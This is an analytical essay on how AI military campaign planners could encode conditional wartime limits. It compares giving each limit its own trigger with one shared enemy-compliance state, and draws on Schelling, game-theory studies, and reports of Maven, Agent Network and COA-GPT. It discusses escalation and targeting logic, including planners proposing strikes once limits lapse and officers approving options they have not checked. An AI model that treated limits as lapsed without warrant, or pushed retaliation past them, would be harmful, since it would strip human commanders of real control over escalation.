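# Separate triggers or one enemy-compliance state for conditional wartime limits in AI campaign planners

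## Conditional limits and the two ways to specify them

States at war rarely do everything they could to each other. A belligerent may leave the enemy's power stations standing, keep its own aircraft behind a certain line, or feed and shelter captured soldiers. A limit is a rule by which a belligerent holds back from an act it could carry out. Some limits are unconditional, meaning that no enemy act can end them. Others are conditional, meaning that one side observes the limit for as long as the other observes a matching restraint, called the limit's counterpart. A breach is an enemy act that breaks the counterpart. A limit's trigger is the condition under which it stops binding, and its release is the lapse that follows.

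A government can leave vague what happens to its wartime limits if the enemy breaks one understanding and keeps the rest, and a human staff can argue about it when the time comes. The designers of an AI system that plans military campaigns have to decide in advance. They could give each limit a separate trigger, so that only the limit matching the breach lapses. Or they could make every limit depend on a shared compliance state, a single variable for whether the enemy is complying, so that one breach can end them all.

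### Why belligerents make restraint conditional

A side that observes a limit puts itself at a military disadvantage, since the enemy power stations and satellites it spares supply arms factories and guide missiles. Making the limit conditional gives the enemy a reason to accept the same disadvantage, because it loses the limit's protection if it breaks its side of the understanding. The condition also spares a government from holding back alone, which is hard to defend to its own soldiers.

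The political scientist Bryan Peeler traces the idea's history in the law of war in the Lieber Institute's *Why Reciprocity Refuses to Die* (2025). The Lieber Code of 1863, one of the first written codes of the law of war, justified restraint by its expected mutual benefit, since an army that treated its prisoners humanely encouraged the enemy to do the same. The Geneva Conventions of 1949 broke with that reasoning by binding states "in all circumstances" and outlawing reprisals against the people they protect. Governments still thought in terms of reciprocity. When the Additional Protocols of 1977 widened the protections, the United States and the United Kingdom objected that giving irregular fighters prisoner-of-war status, with no guarantee of like treatment in return, would undermine discipline and deterrence. Peeler's cases mostly concern prisoners and detainees, for whom the Conventions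 rule out such conditions. They are good evidence that governments tend to favour reciprocal limits, but weaker evidence about which limits on targets or weapons should be conditional.

The Lieber Institute essay also borrows a distinction between specific and diffuse reciprocity from Robert Keohane, a scholar of international relations. Specific reciprocity is an immediate exchange in which each side complies because the other does. Diffuse reciprocity is a looser expectation that cooperation will bring some reward over time, from the enemy or from third parties. Both planner designs fall under specific reciprocity, because in both a breach has a definite and prompt consequence. Separate triggers create a small bargain between the belligerents for each kind of act, while a shared state creates one large bargain in which each side offers general restraint in return for the same.

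### What AI campaign planners do

A campaign is a series of military operations that together serve a war aim. Most Western armed forces plan campaigns at the operational level of command, where staffs translate strategic objectives into tactical actions (Hochfellner, 2026, *Operational Art In The Digital Age*). An AI campaign planner is a system that proposes or selects such sequences of operations.

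The harm a badly specified limit can do depends on the planner's role. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025), a study of language models in simulated crises, distinguishes chatbots that advise a human, systems that suggest courses of action (candidate plans) but cannot execute them, and agents with the authority to act. A chatbot might wrongly tell an officer that a limit has lapsed. A system that suggests courses of action might fill the commander's list with options that the limit should have excluded. An agent might carry out a strike that the limit should have prevented.

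By late 2026 the public evidence, most of it American, concerned advice and proposals. The fullest first-hand account is *AI Is Being Misunderstood as a Breakthrough in Planning. It's Not* (Denzel, 2026), by a Marine Corps planner at U.S. Forces Japan. He and his colleagues used large language models, including Anthropic's Claude Sonnet on classified networks, during live campaign planning. The models synthesised material, drafted text and produced a series of tidy accounts of the command's roles and missions. Each account failed somewhere, usually by subordinating one role to another, and the planners used these failures to find the points that needed a decision from the commander, who remained responsible for ranking the objectives.

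U.S. Space Command used a more formal process. Its *USSPACECOM hosts first AI-enabled summit* (2025) describes a November 2025 planning summit that brought together more than 70 leaders. The command's directorates and components received five campaign objectives. They selected doctrine and reference documents for the AI tools to process, then checked the output, a method one official summed up as "AI generated, human curated". The results fed into the command's campaign order for 2026.

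Official plans go further than these uses. Defense One (2025) reported that Thunderforge, a system built on language models for the American commands in Europe and the Indo-Pacific, is to help with "campaign development, theater-wide resource allocation, and strategic assessment". Drinkall adds that it is also intended to draft plans and orders and to automate wargaming of courses of action. In January 2026 the Department of War (the American government's current name for the Department of Defense) announced Agent Network in *War Department Launches AI Acceleration Strategy to Secure American Military AI Dominance*. The project was to cover decision support "from campaign planning to kill chain execution", where the kill chain is the steps from finding a target to striking it. When the project launched in June, the department's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle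 Management and Targeting* described it more modestly, with AI agents that scan intelligence and operational systems and give commanders options within seconds, but do not select or strike targets on their own.

The use of AI in targeting was well ahead of its use in campaign planning. Stanley (2026), the department's chief digital and AI officer, told Congress in *Written Statement for the Record* that the Maven Smart System and a companion data platform had enabled American forces to strike more than 13,000 targets in the war with Iran. His office's "Agentic Warfighting" initiative with European Command was still in development. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco (2026), in *Beyond Targeting*, found that every American combatant command held Maven licences by early 2026, but that armed forces adopting such systems usually used them for targeting. The two also worked out uses in ammunition supply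 and air tasking in detail, but these did not yet exist.

Trials suggest that AI planners are fast, at least on prepared problems. In a 2025 trial at Nellis Air Force Base, an AI system produced courses of action in less than a minute with a 97 percent viability rating, while human planners took about 19 minutes and reached 48 percent. Richards and Arrington, who report the comparison in *The Machine Staff* (2026), add that a single vendor had cleaned and standardised the data beforehand and that the exercise lasted two weeks. Viability meant roughly whether a plan could work given fuel and forces, so the rating doesn't measure how the system would handle a limit that depends on the enemy. In July 2026 the Army also tried an experimental program, COA-GPT, in a large exercise in California. The program lets soldiers generate and compare options, according to DVIDS's *Army data researchers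 reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning*.

None of these accounts describes a planner whose limits lapse when the enemy breaks a matching one, or indicates which of the two designs such a planner would follow. Classified specifications may differ. Little has been written on the question itself, and the arguments for and against each design come mostly from older debates about war and about cooperation between rivals.

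### Two states and five limits

The two designs are easier to compare in a fictional war, because readers have no loyalty to either side. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability*, which describes crisis wargames the Washington think tank ran in 2023, used fictional states for much the same reason.

Aldora and Brenn are at war. They share a land border and a strait through which both of them trade. Aldora uses an AI campaign planner, and its government has set five limits:

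1. Aldora does not strike power stations.
2. Aldora does not attack satellites.
3. Aldora does not strike anything beyond a line that runs some way inside Brenn.
4. Aldora does not mine the strait.
5. Aldora treats prisoners humanely.

The limits on power stations, satellites, the border line and the strait are conditional. Each has a counterpart, which is the same restraint on Brenn's side. For the border line, the counterpart is that Brenn does not strike beyond a corresponding line inside Aldora. The limit on the treatment of prisoners is unconditional, so Aldora must feed its prisoners even if Brenn starves the ones it holds.

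With separate triggers, the planner's rule for the conditional limits is:

> For each i from 1 to 4, limit i lapses if and only if Brenn has breached counterpart i.

With a shared compliance state, the rule is:

> Limits 1 to 4 all lapse if and only if the variable "enemy compliant" is false.

The shared rule is incomplete until the designers decide what turns the variable false. In the simplest version, a breach of any one of the four counterparts is enough. A more tolerant version might require several breaches or an especially grave one. The designers must also decide whether Brenn's treatment of prisoners counts. Aldora's duty to its captives holds whatever Brenn does, but a designer could let the abuse of Aldoran prisoners turn "enemy compliant" false and so release the four conditional limits. In the simplest version, such abuse does not affect the variable, which depends only on the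 four counterparts. Under separate triggers the question does not arise, because the abuse of prisoners is not the counterpart of any conditional limit.

Suppose Brenn hits one Aldoran power station. The station is close to the border, on the near side of Aldora's own line, so the attack breaches only one counterpart.

| What Aldora's planner may do after the attack | Separate triggers | Shared compliance state |
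|---|---|---|
| Strike Brenn's power stations | Yes, short of the border line | Yes, anywhere |
| Attack Brenn's satellites | No | Yes |
| Strike beyond the border line | No | Yes |
| Mine the strait | No | Yes |
| Treat prisoners inhumanely | No | No |

The entry for power stations has a qualification because limits can overlap. A power station deep inside Brenn falls under both the limit on power stations and the border line, so with separate triggers both must lapse before the planner may propose a strike on it. If Brenn had hit a power station far inside Aldora, that one missile would have breached the counterparts of both limits, and separate triggers would have released both limits.

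A response in kind stays within the same class of act, such as striking a power station after the enemy strikes one. A cross-limit response releases a different limit, such as by mining the strait after the enemy strikes a power station. Separate triggers permit only responses in kind, while a shared state permits both.

Separate triggers release one limit for each counterpart Brenn breaches, while the simplest shared state releases all four limits after the first breach. Brenn can keep or break each of the four counterparts, which gives 16 possible combinations. The two designs permit the same things only when Brenn has kept all four or broken all four. In the other 14 combinations, the shared state permits more. How much the choice of design matters in practice therefore depends largely on how often a real enemy breaks some limits and keeps others.

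Neither rule covers whether a limit returns once the enemy stops the offending conduct. Designers can add the same provision for this to either rule, so the two do not differ on this point.

### What the planner believes, may do and chooses to do

Both rules concern permission, which is easy to confuse with the planner's beliefs about the enemy and with the operations it proposes.

Suppose the planner is now less certain what caused the explosion that wrecked the power station. It assigns a probability of 0.7 to a missile fired by Brenn and 0.3 to an industrial accident. It may also raise its estimate that Brenn will attack Aldora's satellites within the week, perhaps from 5 percent to 20. These estimates can change gradually, but permission under either rule is all or nothing, so the designers need a standard for when a suspected breach counts as one. They might set a threshold, such as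 a probability of 0.95, or require a named officer to declare the breach. Under either standard, a probability of 0.7 does not yet lift any limit.

Separate triggers restrict what a planner may propose, not what it may believe, so they don't make it naive about a treacherous enemy. After a single attack, the planner can conclude that Brenn no longer cares about restraint of any kind, and it can act on that conclusion in any way the limits allow. It can propose moving Aldora's satellites to safer orbits or rerouting merchant ships before any mines appear, but it may not propose attacking Brenn's satellites.

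In the rule, "enemy compliant" is a switch that changes what Aldora may do, but the name can lead to the same mistake in the opposite direction because it sounds like an estimate of how Brenn is behaving. A planner's estimates and its permissions can be structured differently. Designers could give a planner one overall estimate of Brenn's reliability, which it updates on every piece of evidence, and still attach a separate trigger to each limit. They could also have it estimate the risk of each kind of attack separately but use a single switch for all four permissions.

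Releasing a limit permits an act but does not require it, and a planner may have good reason not to act. Under a shared state, Aldora's planner may mine the strait after the attack on the power station, but it might never propose doing so because mines would also stop Aldora's own trade. Two planners with different rules could then produce identical plans for the strait, and a reader could not tell from the plans alone that the rules differ.

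The same ambiguity makes it hard to tell why a planner has crossed a limit. Suppose that, after the attack on the power station, the planner proposes to disable a Brenn satellite. It may have misread the evidence and concluded that Brenn had attacked a satellite first. It may have correctly judged that Brenn had not, but treated the limit on satellites as lapsed anyway, which is an error in applying the rule if the limits have separate triggers. Or it may have had a shared state and used a permission its designers gave it, in which case it worked as designed and any objection should be to the design.

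When the planner only proposes, a human makes the final choice, as the Department of War promises for Agent Network. The commander can strike out any option that breaks a limit, but the planner's own rule still matters if nobody checks the options against the limits. Denzel reports seeing staffs act as though a coherent machine recommendation could replace a decision. Richards and Arrington want AI to shrink the part of a headquarters that produces information, while largely preserving the people who coordinate it and answer for it. Those people would receive options within seconds, some of which might depend on a lapsed limit. Unless the planner lists that limit and the breach that released it with each such option, the officer approving the plan may not notice that there was a limit to check.

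## The case for giving each limit its own trigger

With separate triggers, an officer reviewing a plan can trace each released limit to one enemy act, usually of the same kind as the conduct the limit had barred. The oldest argument for this design starts from the fact that the enemy can trace it too.

### Lines that both sides can recognise

Belligerents who hardly communicate still have to settle where restraint begins and ends. The American economist Thomas Schelling (1980) used a map exercise to explore how they might do this in *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960. He asked people to command one of two opposing forces and draw the line their troops should occupy, without knowing what the other commander would draw. The troops would fight if the two lines overlapped or left a gap. On one side, 14 of the 22 people drew their line exactly along the river on the map. The 15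 people across both sides who ignored the river drew 14 different lines, and only one of the 56 possible pairings of these people with an opponent avoided a clash.

Schelling concluded that a tacit agreement needs terms that differ in kind from the alternatives, because a difference of degree gives nobody an obvious place to stop. The belligerents of the Second World War did not use gas. "No gas" was a simple rule, whereas "some gas" would have raised questions about how much, where and under what circumstances. In Korea, American forces did not bomb across the Yalu River or use nuclear weapons. The map exercise was informal and nobody in it was at war. Schelling thought the two wars were better evidence than the exercise that limits are possible, and he offered the theory as a guide to where belligerents would find them.

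Retaliation can make these limits unclear. Schelling argued that if the retaliating side picks any method and place it likes, its enemy will struggle to tell which limits that side still proposes to keep, and so cannot accept them in its own next move. Once belligerents have broken the old rules, they may not find new ones in time to stop the war from widening.

Schelling (1966) took the point further in a chapter of *Arms and Influence* on what he called the idiom of military action. Isegoria's blog post *A restrained war involves some degree of collaboration between adversaries* (2026) reprints long extracts from it. He observed that governments tend "to keep things in the same currency". If Moscow restricted the travel of American diplomats, Washington's first thought was to restrict Soviet diplomats, not to retaliate over fisheries. He also described a reprisal as an act that the retaliator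 had been withholding and would have continued to withhold if the other side had kept the bargain, which is very close to the definition of a conditional limit.

Suppose Aldora answers the attack on its power station by wrecking one of Brenn's. Brenn's government can work out which act provoked the strike, what will follow if it repeats the act, and what it must stop doing to restore the old limit. If Aldora mines the strait instead, Brenn has to guess whether the mines are a response to the power station attack, a move in a shipping dispute, or the start of a general escalation. It also cannot tell whether sparing power stations would lead Aldora to clear the mines.

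Under a shared state, a careful commander might still choose to respond in kind, which the enemy can more easily understand. But a planner that ranks options by their military effect won't favor that response for its clarity unless its designers build in that preference. Separate triggers prevent the planner from breaking other limits in response, because each violation lifts only the matching limit.

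The benefit depends on Brenn being able to recognise the limits. Aldora's limits on mines and satellites are easy to recognise because both are all-or-none. A border line that follows a river can work as Schelling's did, but one defined by coordinates known only to Aldora's staff cannot. Bargaining by deeds leaves "little room for fine print", as Schelling put it, so a planner with forty finely drawn limits, each with its own trigger, would lose much of this benefit.

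The enemy must also know that it committed the act that set off the trigger. An April 2024 essay in the New Statesman describes Schelling's praise for the American air raids of August 1964 on North Vietnamese naval bases. He called them "appropriate" because they hit facilities connected with a reported attack on the destroyer USS Maddox, and "neat" because they then stopped. But Washington was mistaken about the attack, so the North Vietnamese missed the message. Later American attempts to convey nuance by bombing Vietnam also did poorly.

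Governments also do not always want to answer in kind. In late 1964 Syrian artillery, which had often traded fire with Israeli outposts, shelled civilians. Israel usually replied with ground fire, but this time it sent aircraft against the batteries. Schelling had heard that Israeli leaders thought a serious departure from routine deserved one in return, even at the risk of a larger war. Breaking the pattern can convey alarm or anger well enough, but it is much worse at conveying which conduct would restore the previous rules.

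### Keeping errors small

A planner or its operators will sometimes record a breach that didn't happen, or blame Brenn for an accident or another party's act. Suppose each of Aldora's four conditional limits has a 3 percent chance of such a false alarm each month, and that the false alarms are independent. The 3 percent figure was chosen to keep the arithmetic simple and isn't an estimate from any war.

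With separate triggers, the expected number of limits that lapse wrongly in a month is 4 × 0.03, or 0.12. The simplest shared state fails if there is a false alarm about any of the four counterparts, which has a monthly probability of 1 − 0.97⁴, or about 0.115. Each failure releases all four limits, so the expected number is 4 × 0.115, or 0.46, nearly four times as many.

| With a 3% monthly false-alarm rate on each of four limits | Separate triggers | Shared compliance state |
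|---|---|---|
| Chance that a given limit lapses wrongly in a month | 3% | 11.5% |
| Expected number of limits wrongly released in a month | 0.12 | 0.46 |
| Chance that a given limit lapses wrongly at least once in a year | 31% | 77% |
| Chance that all four lapse wrongly at some point in a year | 0.9% | 77% |

With separate triggers, a false alarm affects only one limit instead of all of them. They don't reduce the number of false alarms, and under either design the chance of at least one in a year is 77 percent. But on average, a limit with its own trigger would last 33 months before its first false alarm, while the shared state would last less than nine.

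*Behavioral Mistakes Support Cooperation in an N-Person Repeated Public Goods Game* (2021) uses the same expression, (1 − ε)ⁿ, for the probability that none of n conditional cooperators makes a mistake in a given round, where ε is each player's chance of error. If they all follow the strictest strategy, one mistake leads the rest to retaliate and ends mutual cooperation. With ε at 0.03 and n at 4, the formula gives the 88.5 percent above. The paper's errors come from separate players, whereas here they come from separate limits between the same two states. The paper also finds that mistakes can support cooperation, so it is not a general argument against strictness.

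The benefit of separate triggers depends a good deal on whether the false alarms are independent. If one corrupted data feed always produced all four together, either design would lose all four limits in 3 percent of months, an expected 0.12 limits lost per month. With separate triggers, the expected number is 0.12 however the errors are related, but with a shared state it can be anywhere from 0.12 to 0.48. Designers who want the full benefit therefore have to separate the detection of breaches as well as the rules, for instance by using different sensors for satellites and mines.

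The comparison also assumes the strictest shared state, one that changes after a single breach. A shared state that waited for two breaches would fail less often. *Combination with anti-tit-for-tat remedies problems of tit-for-tat* (2016) similarly describes tit-for-two-tats, which retaliates only after two defections in a row, as more tolerant than tit-for-tat.

Blame can be hard to assign even when nobody doubts that an attack took place. In March 2026 Israeli aircraft struck Iran's South Pars gas field, and Iran then fired missiles at gas facilities in Qatar. Hindustan Times' *Trump dials down after Iran hits world's largest LNG plant in Qatar* reported that President Trump said the United States had known nothing about the Israeli strike and Qatar had played no part in it. Dnews' Greek-language report *Τραμπ* said that American and Israeli officials contradicted him about the US role,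 saying the White House had coordinated and approved the strike. Trump also said that Iran had wrongly believed Qatar was involved.

An Iranian planner with a limit on attacking American gas facilities would have had to decide whether this was an American breach, when the president denied it and unnamed officials contradicted him. With separate triggers, wrongly finding a breach would have removed only that limit. Separate triggers would not have stopped Iran from hitting the wrong country, though. Iran answered an attack on gas facilities by attacking gas facilities, and by Trump's account it still hit a state that had done nothing.

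Schelling's own account also fits cases with several parties least well. Womack, in *Contra Schelling*, objects that Schelling's coercive strategy rests on the background assumptions of the Cold War, which Womack thinks are a poor guide to the present world. Two rivals who watch each other closely can usually tell whose act they are answering. When allies strike on their own, or claim to have done so, retaliation in kind may fall on a government that denies any part in the breach. This weakens the argument from legibility but strengthens the argument from error, since mistaken blame is likely to be more common.

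### What one breach can cost

Even a real breach may warrant only a limited response. Suppose Aldora's government estimates how much harm it would suffer if both sides abandoned each mutual restraint, and assigns 10 to power stations, 20 to satellites, 30 to the border line and 40 to the strait. Brenn then hits a power station near the border. With separate triggers, Aldora risks a harm of 10 in the exchange that follows. With a shared state, it risks up to 100, mostly from losing restraints that the attack did not breach. If a missile breached two of Brenn's corresponding limits at once, the risk under separate triggers would rise only by the harm assigned to the second limit.

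Separate triggers also preserve the deterrent value of the limits still in force. Under the simplest shared state, Brenn's first breach forfeits the protection of all four limits, so Brenn has little left to lose by attacking satellites or mining the strait the next day. It may even rush to attack Aldora's satellites before Aldora uses its new freedom to attack Brenn's. With separate triggers, Brenn still has the protection of the other three limits to lose, which gives it a reason to respect each of them. Schelling wrote in the passages that Isegoria reprints that coercion depends more on the damage still to come than on the damage already done, so a belligerent must keep an impressive capacity for harm in reserve. He was writing about bombing campaigns, but the reasoning applies equally to limits that a planner has not yet released. In his theory of firewalls, the political scientist James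 Morrow attributes a similar structure to the laws of war. A firewall is an arrangement that stops a breach of one limit from changing what is permitted under another.

This bound limits the kinds of acts the planner may propose, but not their scale. Once the limit on power stations has lapsed, Aldora's planner may propose strikes on every Brenn station short of the border line in return for a single strike. Trump's warning to Iran kept to one class of target but threatened a response far larger than the provocation. He promised no more Israeli attacks on the South Pars gas field, but said that if Iran hit Qatar's gas plants again, the United States would "massively blow up" the field.

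The New Statesman essay shows that declaring bounds on a reprisal may not end the exchange. In April 2024 Iran launched about 320 drones and missiles at Israel after an attack on its consulate in Damascus. Iran claimed to have aimed largely at the base of the aircraft responsible, and it told the UN Security Council that it considered the matter concluded. Israel still promised a "significant, powerful response". According to the essay, when both sides insist on punishing every wrong, neither can let the other's strike be the last. A designer who wants a proportionate planner therefore also needs a rule on the size of a response, whichever of the two designs determines what kind of response is allowed.

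### Restoring one limit at a time

Retaliation in kind can continue after the original dispute ends. Tit-for-tat is the strategy of cooperating at first and then copying the other player's last move. If one of two tit-for-tat players defects by mistake, they can become locked in a cycle of alternating defection, according to *Evolutionary dynamics, intrinsic noise and cycles of co-operation* (2010). Suppose Brenn hits a power station in error while Aldora holds back. In the next round, Aldora copies the strike and Brenn copies Aldora's earlier restraint. They keep swapping roles each round until one of them makes another mistake or gives up the strategy. Players who use win-stay, lose-shift, which repeats a move after a good result and changes it after a bad one, do not become locked in this cycle.

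In *Forgiver Triumphs in Alternating Prisoner's Dilemma* (2013), Zagorsky, Reiter and colleagues examined a large family of simple strategies for players who take turns and sometimes err. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player gains by defecting, but both do worse if both defect than if both cooperate. The population settled into one of a few stable patterns. In one, everybody always defected. In another, everybody played Grim, which cooperates until the first defection and never again. The only cooperative pattern was a mixture of strategies dominated by Forgiver, which resumes cooperating after punishing a defection. A planner that never restores its limits after releasing them is playing Grim, whether it has four triggers or one.

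Separate triggers make a rule for restoring limits easier to write and easier for Brenn to satisfy. Aldora could restore its limit on striking power stations once Brenn has left Aldora's power stations alone for thirty days, whatever else the two states are still fighting over. A shared variable becomes true again only when Brenn is observing all four matching limits. That could happen quickly if Brenn had broken only one. But if Aldora has since used its wider permissions and Brenn has responded in each area, four disputes must be settled first. If each has an even chance of being settled within three months, independently of the others, separate triggers will restore two limits on average in that time. The shared variable has a one in sixteen chance, about 6 percent, of restoring all four, and otherwise restores none.

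Research on people who play several repeated games at once lends this some support. In *Crosstalk in concurrent repeated games impedes direct reciprocity*, Reiter, Hilbe and colleagues (2018) found that when a player's experience in one game affects its conduct in another, reciprocal cooperation is harder to sustain and players must forgive more. A shared compliance state deliberately creates this kind of crosstalk between limits. The parallel is loose, however, because a country may link its limits on purpose and tell the enemy, who can then adjust. *Dynamics of cooperation in concurrent games* also points out that most work on reciprocity assumes people play one game at a time or treat each game as independent. The findings on tit-for-tat and Forgiver therefore describe how a single limit fails and recovers, but they cannot settle whether four limits work better with separate triggers.

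### Enemies that break only the limits that suit them

Separate triggers let an enemy break only the limits where it would gain more from the forbidden act than it would lose when the other side did the same. Suppose Brenn buys most of its electricity from a neutral neighbour, while Aldora depends on its own power stations. Brenn would gain a great deal from attacking power stations and lose little when Aldora replied in kind. It can break the limit on those attacks and keep the protection of its satellites, its interior and its shipping. Aldora's planner must then leave alone even the satellites that guide Brenn's missiles to Aldora's power stations.

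Part of the reply is that the three surviving limits also protect Aldora's own satellites, interior and shipping. If Aldora values that protection more than the freedom to attack Brenn's, then Brenn's selective conduct has ended one poor bargain for Aldora and left three good ones in place. That is a sound reason not to release every limit after a breach. It is a weaker answer to the complaint that a threat to release them all might have prevented the breach, since a shared state links the limits to create that threat.

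Lopsided limits can still hold. Schelling thought that a tacit agreement might well discriminate against one side, because it was the only agreement the two could converge on, and that a belligerent might accept a limited defeat rather than be the first to break the rules. Such a belligerent holds back partly because it fears where the first breach will lead. But this reply is hard to reconcile with the argument from legibility, because the more clearly Aldora tells Brenn that each breach releases only one limit, the more safely Brenn can choose which limits to break.

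Aldora can also respond without releasing any limit. It might fly more missions against targets that no limit protects, such as Brenn's missile launchers, or move air defences to its remaining power stations. It might persuade other states to impose sanctions, or announce that after the war it will prosecute the commanders responsible if the attack was a crime. Schelling distinguished the pressure to recover a military advantage from the wish to punish a breach of the rules. Extra missions and better defences address the first, while sanctions and trials address the second.

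None of these remedies is certain to be enough. Sanctions need the help of third states, and a trial needs a defendant in custody. A state can fight harder within existing limits only if it has capacity to spare, and Schelling described Korea as a war that was "all out" within its limits. If Aldora is already flying every mission it can, Brenn's breach leaves it worse off until it finds some other remedy. Continued restraint may help win support from third states. The Lieber Institute essay notes that Ukraine presents its treatment of Russian prisoners as proof of its commitment to international norms. But a government whose cities have lost power may not have time to wait for support from abroad.

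### Breaches with no answer in kind

Sometimes the matching act would hurt nobody. If Brenn owned no satellites but had missiles that could destroy Aldora's, a separate trigger would give Brenn no reason to hold back, because it would lose nothing if Aldora were released from its limit on attacking satellites. North Vietnam was in Aldora's position in 1965, when, as Schelling noted, the American bombing was one-sided because the North Vietnamese had no military means of responding in kind.

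Aldora can handle some of these cases by choosing a different counterpart before the war or early in it. It could declare that it will spare Brenn's rocket launch site as long as Brenn leaves Aldora's satellites alone. That is still a separate trigger, but the pairing is less obvious than like for like, so Aldora would have to announce it. Schelling thought that one side could do this alone, because a proposal that the enemy has plainly heard can guide both sides even if the enemy never accepts it, provided that no rival proposal causes confusion. Trump's warning over South Pars had the same conditional form, pairing Qatar's gas plants with Iran's gas field. If Aldora picked the launch site only after losing a satellite, Brenn would see an improvised response across limits, with the guesswork that involves.

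Belligerents sometimes observe a limit even when the enemy cannot answer a breach in kind. In his 2008 preface to *Arms and Influence*, Schelling counted five or six wars in which one side had nuclear weapons and did not use them. Britain did not use them against Argentina, nor did the Soviet Union in Afghanistan, though it lost the war there. Schelling attributed this restraint to a taboo that had grown stronger over more than sixty years, but attacks on satellites or power stations carry no comparable stigma. An enemy with nothing similar to lose will probably refrain from such attacks only if Aldora ties the limit in advance to something else the enemy values.

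## The case for one shared compliance state

If Brenn owns no satellites, a separate trigger gives it no reason to spare Aldora's. A shared compliance state does, because Brenn would lose protection for its power stations, interior and shipping if it attacked one. The argument from leverage is that a threat to withdraw restraint everywhere can protect a limit when a threat to withdraw that limit alone would not. Economists developed this argument for companies that compete in several markets, and researchers have since used models and experiments to investigate when it holds.

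### How a strong limit can protect a weak one

A conditional limit is a weak deterrent if the enemy gains more by breaching the matching limit than it would lose from a response in kind. Brenn would be in this position over power stations if it bought most of its electricity abroad. But suppose most of its arms factories lie beyond the border line, where Aldora does not strike. If Brenn expects Aldora to answer an attack on a power station by striking those factories, the attack may no longer be worth making.

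*Evolving cooperation in multichannel games* (Donahue, Hauser and colleagues, 2020) quantifies this kind of threat. In its model, two players meet repeatedly and play two games at once in every round. In each game, a player can cooperate, giving up an amount c to provide the other player with a larger benefit b, or defect, giving up nothing and providing nothing. This "donation game" is a simple prisoner's dilemma. For a wartime limit, c is the military advantage that a side gives up by observing the limit for one round, and b is what that restraint is worth to the enemy. The values of b and c can differ between the two games.

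An unlinked player considers only the other player's last move in the same game, much as a planner with separate triggers considers only the enemy's compliance with the matching limit. Its strategy consists of four probabilities, because in each of the two games it has one chance of cooperating after the other player cooperates there and another after the other player defects. A linked player considers the other player's last move in both games before acting in either, so its strategy needs eight probabilities. Linked players can still treat the games separately, and they can respond in many ways short of defecting in both. The simplest shared compliance state is therefore only one of their possible strategies, and a severe one.

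Donahue and colleagues simulated 50 players who all began by always defecting. From time to time a player tried a random strategy or copied another player, and it was more likely to copy one with a higher payoff. No player worked out which strategy was best. The benefit b was 5 in the first game and 3 in the second, and the cost c was 1 in both. The results are averages over 1,000 simulations.

| Share of moves that were cooperative | Unlinked players | Linked players |
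|---|---|---|
| First game (b = 5) | 74.1% | 87.2% |
| Second game (b = 3) | 37.5% | 64.4% |

Linking helped the weaker game most and the stronger game a little. Unlinked players most often ended up cooperating in the valuable game and defecting in the other, which is how a selective enemy behaves under separate triggers. Most linked players ended up cooperating in both. Successful strategies among linked players responded to a defection in either game by cooperating less in both. It took about 1,000 random newcomers to displace an established, fully cooperative strategy when the games were unlinked, and more than 18,000 when they were linked.

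The reason lies in how much forgiveness each kind of player can afford. To keep the other player cooperating, a strategy must make every defection cost at least as much as it saves. An unlinked player has to manage this within each game, so it can forgive a defection with a probability of at most 1 − c/b. That comes to 80 percent in the first game and 67 percent in the second. A linked player can draw the penalty from either game. After a defection in the second game alone, it needs

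> 5 × (1 − p₁) + 3 × (1 − p₂) ≥ 1

where p₁ and p₂ are its chances of cooperating in the first and second games in the next round. It could forgive the defection completely in the second game and lower its cooperation in the first from 100 to 80 percent. That small cut in the valuable game deters as well as a cut of a third in the other. Leverage can therefore work without the release of every limit, which is more than the argument for a shared state strictly needs.

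### A worked case

The effect is easiest to follow with two fixed rules that Donahue and colleagues analysed for players who also remember their own last move. The unlinked rule is win-stay, lose-shift. In these games, a player following it cooperates in a game if both players made the same move in that game in the last round, and otherwise defects. Under the linked rule, "Cooperate if Coordinated", a player cooperates in every game if the players matched each other's moves in every game in the last round, and otherwise defects in all of them. Under both rules a single defection leads to one round of mutual defection, and then both players go back to cooperating.

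Let Aldora's restraint at the border line be worth 4 to Brenn in each round and its restraint over power stations 1.5. Holding back costs Brenn 1 in each case. Under the unlinked rule, Brenn earns 0.5 a round from mutual restraint over power stations, or 1 over two rounds. If it attacks a power station in the first round, it saves its own cost and still enjoys Aldora's restraint, which gives it 1.5. It then gets nothing in the second round, while both sides attack. Since 1.5 is more than 1, the attack pays. In general, holding back is worthwhile only if

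> 2 × (b − c) ≥ b, which is the same as b ≥ 2c.

The border line passes this test, because 4 is more than 2, and power stations fail it.

Under the linked rule, Brenn earns 3.5 a round by holding back in both areas, or 7 over two rounds. If it attacks only a power station, it gets 4.5 in the first round and nothing in the second, because restraint has lapsed at the border line as well. If it breaches both counterparts at once, it gets 5.5 and then nothing. Both totals are less than the 7 it earns by holding back. Under the linked rule, b has to reach 2c only in total. The benefits add up to 5.5 and twice the costs is 4, so the surplus at the border line makes up for the shortfall over power stations.

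The model assumes that each side gains more from the enemy's restraint in an area than it loses by holding back there itself. That excludes a Brenn with no satellites of its own, but the same calculation still applies. If the border line were worth 5 to Brenn and Aldora's restraint towards satellites were worth nothing, Brenn would get 6 over two rounds by holding back in both areas and at most 5 by any breach. Separate triggers handle this case worst, while a shared state handles it without anyone having to choose a special counterpart in advance.

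This works only if Brenn knows about the link and believes that Aldora will use the permissions a breach would give it. An unannounced shared state would do nothing to prevent a breach, but would still widen the war after one.

### Where the leverage comes from

Linking moves deterrence from one limit to another but does not create any. Bernheim and Whinston showed this in 1990 for companies that compete in several markets and want to keep prices high. *Multigame contact and cooperation* (Montez, Laferrière and colleagues, 2021) explains that companies with more incentive than they need to collude in one market can use the excess to make up for a shortfall in another. If the markets are identical, no market has an excess while another has a shortfall, so linking them adds nothing.

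The two rules from the worked case show the same pattern, and also a less welcome one.

| Value of b in the two games (c = 1 in both) | Unlinked rule | Linked rule |
|---|---|---|
| 4 and 4 | Cooperation holds in both | Cooperation holds in both |
| 1.5 and 1.5 | Fails in both | Fails in both |
| 4 and 1.5 | Holds in the first only | Holds in both |
| 2.2 and 1.5 | Holds in the first only | Fails in both |

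When the benefits are 2.2 and 1.5, the first game's surplus is too small to cover the second's shortfall. The total is 3.7, short of the 4 that the linked rule requires. A player facing that rule does best to defect in both games, so the link destroys cooperation that would have survived in the first game alone. Aldora would lose its sound limit as well as the weak one it was trying to support. Its designers would have to know roughly how much Brenn values each restraint to tell whether the third or fourth row of the table applied, and Brenn has a strong incentive to mislead them.

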